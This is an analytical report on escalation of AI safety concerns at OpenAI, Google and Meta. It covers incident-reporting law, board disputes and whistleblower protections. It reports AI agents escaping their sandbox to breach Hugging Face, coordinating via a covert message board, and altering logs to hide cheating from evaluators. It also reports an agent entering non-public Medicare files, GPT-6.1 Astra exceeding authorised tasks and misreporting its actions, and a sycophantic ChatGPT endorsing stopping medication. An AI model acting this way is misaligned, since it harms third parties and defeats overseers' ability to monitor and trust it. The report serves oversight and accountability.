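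An average rating can hide the people a chatbot harms. Suppose 10,000 people try an update, 6,000 prefer it to the old version, and it encourages 20 to do something dangerous. The test would look like a success. At the same rate, the update would endanger a million of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The expert testers had no such figure to support their doubts because nobody had built a test to produce one.

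After the update was released, users quickly found problems the tests had missed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports that ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

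OpenAI monitored feedback and early usage over the weekend. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints about ChatGPT's flattery.

These complaints had advantages over the swimmer's. Many people made them within days, often in public, and OpenAI still had the old version ready to restore. The company has not said how much of the feedback came through its own reporting tools, so it's hard to know whether private reports alone would have been enough.

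OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

Under these rules, the testers' doubts in April would have been formal grounds for delay, but OpenAI still decides how strong such doubts must be. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification of them. It also asked who had approved the update. The SAG probably had no formal reason to review it, since flattery isn't among the dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Allan Brooks's conversations took place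 in May, after the rollback, so restoring the old version did not completely solve the problem.

### When the company may have broken its own rules

An outsider has a stronger case if they can point to a promise the company has broken. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI designed those safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

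According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had tried to clarify the requirement in the safety report it released with the model. That report and the framework are public, so an ordinary user could in principle have made the same allegation.

The Midas Project could not make the SAG reopen its review. But under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The company therefore has much more reason to show its lawyers and safety staff an allegation that it broke its framework than a user's complaint that the chatbot is too encouraging. This route has a weakness, because a company can reduce its risk of a violation by making fewer promises or wording them loosely.

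### When the law requires a report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, they must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

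The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident. They include a death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

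The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the bill summary that Sidley reproduces. This gives users a way to report incidents that the company does not control. It wouldn't help the swimmer, because he came to no harm. Even if he had nearly drowned, he would have to argue that the chatbot's bad advice amounted to a loss of control over the chatbot.

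The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits users' complaints better. Companies sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadlines for a first report to the authorities run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

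| Type of serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A first report can be incomplete. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

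The code counts harm to mental health as harm to health, so a case like Brooks's might qualify if it happened in the EU. The code suggests that companies look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, and make it easier for users to report them. A message to a help desk could therefore lead to a report to the authorities within days, if someone at the company recognised that it described such an incident.

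### When the press or the courts get involved

Publicity can lead a company to escalate a matter even when no rule requires it. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI responded that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. It then said it would develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach.

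OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, consider whether it affected anyone outside the company and decide whether to publish the case.

OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the incidents that matter most to outsiders have no deadline. Users can't flag a case themselves, but an employee who reads a user's complaint could do it for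 them.

Courts and prosecutors can obtain records that a user could never demand. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about its agents' cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena does not mean he has found a violation. But such pressure often comes after the damage. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police only after the killings at Tumbler Ridge. Journalists also choose stories that are new or alarming, so they are unlikely to cover the hundredth person to receive dangerous encouragement from a chatbot.

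### Hugging Face: slow escalation, quick disclosure

An internal team at OpenAI noticed warning signs in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate tests left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

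Staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test on 27 June and identified the message board again, but they let the test continue. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a server that supplied software packages. The responders took the server offline, and the company blocked the weaknesses it had found before tests resumed two days later.

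That was a sensible response to a hacked server, but the larger problem was that the agents were cooperating without permission. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance at that time. The responders in June had known about the board, but the information did not reach these leaders, who most needed it.

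Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether the breach had affected its own data.

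On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection that day and the public on 21 July.

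OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board to understand what its agents had done, and one more day to disclose it. The company published two accounts of the delay on 26 August. In the technical report, it writes that earlier signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the blog post it writes that they "should have". The blog post is closer to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

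A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC oversaw the review that followed. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It is also working on a way to end tests if paged staff don't respond quickly. It estimates that its newer monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. These changes should help most in cases like the one on 27 June, when people had the facts but apparently no clear rule requiring them to escalate them.

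SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also has a category for models that deceive their developer, and the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

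OpenAI's technical report records that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide cheating from the evaluator. A regulator could argue that this was reportable deception but would also have to show that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Politico reported that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI has since asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

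Whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach depends on which model was responsible. The reporting duty begins once a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was for internal use only, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Its agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the EU treated that as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account of the statement does not name them.

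### Medicare: a month between discovery and notice

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about another of its agents. On 18 June 2026, US time, the agent was researching medical spending when it accessed non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September.

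The notice came 84 days after the agent got in, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had no record of the incident for up to 55 of those days, and then had a record for at least 29 days before it told the agency.

OpenAI said it spent the second delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts was reasonable, but the company could have sent a provisional warning first, as it did with Hugging Face. An early warning matters because someone else might get in through the same weakness during the investigation.

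The e-mail arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Australian staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until 19 September, nine days after the e-mail, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

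Something similar can happen to a serious complaint at a company's help desk. The message arrived in a general inbox, and staff classified it as "low" impact because they had no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. That was fair as a measure of the damage to data, but staff gave little weight to the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Altman had acknowledged OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

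Six days after the e-mail, OpenAI published its disclosure framework, and none of the six reports mentioned Medicare. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to the slower track for cases that affect third parties. The Australian government did not seek quick publicity either. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese announced the breach later that month.

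No AI-specific deadline clearly applied. Nobody was hurt, so most of SB 53's categories did not apply, and the EU's rules do not fit the case of an internal model entering an Australian website well. The table shows when the deadlines would have passed if both incidents had been reportable, counting from the day OpenAI identified each one.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare site |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 18 June |
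| OpenAI identifies the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches | 25 July | 17 August |
| SB 53's 15-day deadline | 4 August | 27 August |

In the Medicare case, either deadline would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator at least two weeks before it told Services Australia. The regulator would still have had to pass the warning on to Services Australia, because these rules require companies to report to the authorities in California or the EU, not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 55 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the incident.

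## Cases in which executives overruled, bypassed or acted on safety concerns

Outsiders rarely learn what happens after a safety concern reaches an executive or a director. Most of what they know comes from leaks, former directors and lawsuits. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has been especially useful because several of the company's former leaders testified under oath about disputes that companies usually keep private.

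### Models that skipped the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review new models before release. Former directors and executives have described several occasions in 2022 and 2023 when Altman or Microsoft bypassed the DSB or misreported its decisions.

According to a March 2025 report by Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the board, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. Altman may have misremembered, or repeated what somebody told him.

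Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India without the DSB's approval. US Congress members Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied the testing, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The reversal makes this the best established of the DSB disputes, but it doesn't show who at either company knew the review hadn't happened.

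According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors heard about the India test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. OpenAI had no anonymous hotline yet, so the directors learned of the skipped review only because an employee was willing to raise it in person.

The clearest sworn testimony concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

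OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had described the same episode in a 2023 memo to directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The heading refers to Jason Kwon, the executive who later defended the company's handling of Tumbler Ridge. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever conceded to OpenAI's lawyer that he had never asked Kwon about it. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB in the end, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

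Sutskever's memo shows that Murati was claiming in 2023, before Musk filed his lawsuit, that Altman had misled her. She therefore did not invent the claim for the trial, though the memo can't confirm that it is true.

Toner claimed in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes (reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She said this made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. She also claimed that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation when directors raised concerns (Fortune, 2024).

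OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, told the podcast that interviewed Toner that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He cited an outside review which, according to OpenAI, found that the board had not removed Altman over product safety. His reply does not settle whether Altman gave directors wrong information about the DSB.

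The DSB's procedures were unpolished, which makes it more plausible that a busy chief executive honestly lost track of which features it had approved. At the trial, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. An honest mistake becomes a less convincing explanation with each further incident, but the accounts of Toner, Murati and Sutskever are not fully independent, because they had discussed Altman with one another or with the same directors.

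Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she had reasons to favour his side. Unlike the other complaints, hers is about the board not being told, which could have angered directors even if the product had passed every required test.

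In April 2025, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had since consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former employee told the same publication that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Employees who don't know that a review was due can't report that it was skipped.

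A company can also hold a safety review but give it too little time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff had felt pressured to finish GPT-4o's safety tests in time for its May launch. An OpenAI representative replied that the Preparedness team had the full support of top executives. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices remained "really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't very fair. Rushed testing is harder to challenge than a missing approval because the paperwork exists and the dispute is about whether it is good enough.

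### The executives who went to the board

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 after two of his most senior colleagues gave them evidence against him. He returned four days later.

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board. He testified that for at least a year he had considered replacing Altman, but thought it impossible while most directors were "obviously friendly with Sam". After several departures changed the balance of the board, he began talking to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One or more of them asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them.

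Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Murati had given him most or all of the screenshots in it. He thought Altman should be dismissed.

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing e-mail because he worried that it would leak. He testified that he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear". He wrote a second memo about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two memos together may account for the roughly 70 pages of material that The New Yorker counted, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #16*. Lawyers kept copies of the e-mails.

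One section of the memo had the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". This is an allegation, and Sutskever never spoke to Diane Yoon, who attended the meetings in question. If it is true, even one of OpenAI's most senior people faced the subtle retaliation that some AI company employees fear.

People disagree about what Murati intended. Isaac (2024) reported in March that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before his removal. She replied in a note to staff that she had only answered directors who came to her, and that Altman already knew everything she told them. According to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, she described him at the trial as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but said her issues were "very much around management". She had not wanted the board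 to dismiss him.

Murati therefore supplied much of the case for a decision she then opposed. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judges that her documents mostly make her story more confusing. But her position isn't necessarily contradictory, because an employee can want directors to know about a problem without wanting the remedy they choose, and she can't control what they do with the evidence once she has handed it over.

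### How the board lost

The directors removed Altman on 17 November 2023. They told the public that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive and pressed them for a fuller justification. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial.

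More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft also opposed Altman's removal. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Her answer was defensible under the charter of a non-profit that put safety ahead of its own survival, but it gave employees little reason to trust the board with their jobs.

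Sutskever reversed his position within days. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or its main investor.

Some of the evidence they had collected was weak. Sutskever claimed in his memo, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job running the start-up investor Y Combinator. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive, and he didn't check it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has disputed a similar account in The New Yorker. Sutskever also suggested people for the directors to interview, but he could not recall discussing those interviews with the directors. He now thinks the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

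Sutskever gave this testimony while he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of the process helped OpenAI. But when the company's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the DSB episode, he said no, and that he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors had a difficult choice. If they had interviewed a dozen witnesses, Altman would probably have found out and could have organised his defence before they reached a conclusion. An outside law firm could have checked the most serious claims first, starting with the one about the DSB, since there should have been documents to check it against. One proven case of Altman misleading the board about a safety review would have been easier to explain to employees than a general loss of trust.

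Personal conflicts also made the directors' motives harder to judge. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Fortune reported her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported her leaving. He also testified that directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after Altman's removal. These events gave Toner's critics another explanation for the dismissal, but they do not show that she was wrong about the safety reviews.

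### The outside review and the trial

A special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full findings. According to the summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

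That finding, which OpenAI often cites against Toner, is compatible with her account. Directors may lose trust in a chief executive partly because he misinforms them about safety reviews, even if they don't believe that any particular product is dangerous. The summary does not address the disputed DSB approvals, so an outsider can't tell whether WilmerHale examined them and found nothing wrong or treated them as a minor part of a management dispute.

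The review led to one lasting change for ordinary employees. OpenAI announced, along with the summary, the anonymous hotline that became the Integrity Line.

Toner and McCauley were more pessimistic. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes an article in which they argued that self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried would not suffice "even with every advantage", and that companies need outside regulation. The events partly support this argument, since a board with the legal power to dismiss its chief executive still lost to him, but a better-prepared board might have won.

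The dispute resurfaced in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission went to trial in Oakland, California. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyers cited Altman's 2023 removal as a sign that even his own board had not trusted him.

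The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors about safety reviews, because the jury did not have to decide that question.

### Google's reviewers and the launch of Bard

In March 2023, Google was preparing to release the chatbot Bard in response to ChatGPT. Two employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, The New York Times reported the following month. Their director, Jen Gennai, edited their risk assessment before it went to senior executives. Bloomberg described her as having overruled it.

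Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against a launch, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks for the executives to consider. Google released Bard that month and labeled it an experiment.

The reviewers had relevant expertise and had used the proper channel, but they had no way to make sure that their own recommendation reached the executives who would decide. Even if Gennai's edits improved the document, Google could have sent both versions to the executives, who would then have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

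### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

Meta's staff formally reviewed and approved rules that let its chatbots hold sensual chats with children. In August 2025, Reuters described the internal document containing the rules, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which runs to more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot behaviour employees and contractors should treat as acceptable, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

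*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* explains that Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not to describe sexual actions to a child during role play. The rules also let chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Global News reported that, according to the rules document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

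Meta confirmed that the document was real. It removed the passages about romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them that month. According to The Decoder, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such content "inconsistent with our policies" and said it "never should have been allowed". *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* noted that Meta did not change several other passages Reuters had highlighted.

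Stone's explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a document that the legal and policy departments have approved is company policy in any ordinary sense. Meta may have meant that the document conflicted with broader rules about children, but then the reviewers had either missed the conflict or accepted it. Reuters did note the mitigating point that the standards set the limits of what staff should tolerate and did not present every permitted answer as desirable.

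Part of the reason may be what Meta's leaders wanted. Reuters reported separately that month, citing people familiar with the meetings, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on that claim. Reviewers who know that the chief executive dislikes restrictions may approve a borderline rule without being ordered to.

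It isn't publicly known whether anyone at Meta objected. If Meta had applied OpenAI's test for safety concerns, which is whether the right people decided with enough information, an engineer's objection would have failed because lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist had all approved the text. Yet Meta dropped the passages as soon as a journalist asked about them.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

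OpenAI acted on its own safety tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company had intended to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could create a safety risk, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports. For example, if a user asked such a model to tidy one folder, it might also delete files in another, then report that it had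 touched only the first.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. A model that tries harder to finish a job may also be more likely to ignore limits that stand in its way. Jain called the decision a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

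OpenAI has not disclosed the test scores, the passing threshold, or whether Jain's team, the SAG, Altman or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) made the decision. The Preparedness Framework does not obviously require such a decision, because deception is not one of the dangers it tracks. OpenAI made a more relevant promise after withdrawing a sycophantic update in 2025, when it said it would let problems such as deception block a launch. If the company was following that promise, the earlier failure influenced this decision.

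OpenAI shelved the release at a bad time, just before its annual developer conference and on the day its rival Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But releasing the model would have been risky too. OpenAI was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI lost time by shelving the release, but it kept part of its investment because it could train the underlying model further.

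Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), published the same week, describes e-mails in which staff worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. If that account is right, OpenAI acted on test results about a planned product but not on employees' warnings about the tests themselves. Acting on those warnings would have meant slowing the research that future models depend on, whereas holding back GPT-6.1 delayed one product that already had a predecessor on sale.

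### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who raised the concern, and with whom | What the process required | Who decided | What followed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | An employee, in a hallway, with a director | DSB review before release | Microsoft ran the test; who approved it is unclear | The test went ahead without review | Good: Microsoft reversed its denial |
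| Altman's removal, 2023 | Sutskever, with Murati's material, with three directors | No known procedure for reports about the chief executive | The board | Removal, then return after four days | Sworn testimony, some of it second-hand |
| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers, with their director | A risk assessment | Google's executives | Launch as an "experiment" | Press reports, with a reply from the director |
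| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reuters, with the company | Approval by several departments | Legal, policy and engineering staff | Meta removed some passages | Strong: Meta confirmed the document |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's testers, with its safety leaders | An internal standard for alignment | OpenAI, which has not said who | OpenAI shelved the release | An executive's statement, without test data |

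The channel used to raise a concern explains little about the outcome. Google's reviewers used the official procedure but did not stop the launch, while OpenAI's directors learned something in a hallway conversation that they had not learned in a formal meeting. No one in these cases is known to have used an anonymous hotline. A formal channel seems to matter most when the people who use it can delay a launch. OpenAI's testers apparently worked under a standard that a model had to meet before launch, whereas Google's reviewers wrote a document that their director could edit.

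Evidence probably made more difference. OpenAI's testers could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor and show that the new model was worse. Executives can dismiss a colleague's unease more easily than a measured decline, and OpenAI dismissed its testers' doubts about the sycophantic update. Sutskever's second-hand claims were weaker still, and the board never gave employees enough evidence to judge them. But clear evidence doesn't always lead to action, as when Meta's reviewers saw the offending rules and approved them.

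The decision-makers' incentives fit the outcomes better. At Google and Meta, executives wanted to catch up with rivals or make their products more engaging, and the safety objections stood in the way. At OpenAI in September 2026, caution was also largely in the company's interest, because another incident could have led to a court order or new laws. The decision may still have been sincere, but a harder test would be a dangerous model that OpenAI could release without outsiders noticing the danger.

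Outside pressure changed the outcome in several of these cases, though not always in favour of safety. A journalist's questions led Meta to act within weeks. Employees and Microsoft, worried about their jobs and investment, helped restore a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. The leaders who decided against calling the police about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter faced no outside pressure in 2025, because nobody outside the company knew about her account.

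These comparisons are only suggestive, since the public cases are few and not a random sample. A concern that a manager fixes the same afternoon doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a news story. Suppose employees at one company raise 200 serious concerns in a year, and executives accept 160 and wrongly reject 40. If one in 80 accepted concerns becomes public, and one in five rejected concerns does, outsiders will hear of two accepted concerns and eight rejected ones, and the company will seem to reject 80% of serious concerns instead of 20%.

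The bias can also make a company look better than it should. OpenAI chose to have an executive discuss GPT-6.1 Astra, and it has an interest in publicising a decision that makes it look careful. Rejected concerns can also stay hidden, especially when the danger never materialises or the employee leaves quietly. Nobody can correct for either effect without knowing how many accepted and rejected concerns remain private.

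Uneven disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. OpenAI appears so often partly because Musk sued it and his lawyers could question its former leaders under oath. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and worked with cybersecurity companies to fix the flaws the model had found, but it has not published an account of who argued for what inside the company. Its staff may have agreed from the start or argued as bitterly as anyone at OpenAI.

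## What the law requires of internal channels and how it protects people who report

Outsiders heard little about disputes inside OpenAI before 2024, partly because the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI has since dropped that demand, California has passed a law to protect some AI employees who raise concerns, and the EU has extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. These laws help people who report a broken rule or a possible catastrophe, but they do much less for someone like the engineer in the reservoir case, who believes a lawful product is harming its users.

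### The agreements OpenAI asked leavers to sign

A confidentiality agreement stops people from revealing a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause stops them from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and the facts are already public. OpenAI's exit agreements imposed a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and a former employee who broke it could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

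Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Koch founded AIWI, and the article argues for stronger protection. OpenAI backed down after Vox reported on the clauses in May 2024. It later told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees.

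That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

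The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked for "a culture of open criticism". Its most contentious request was that companies not punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

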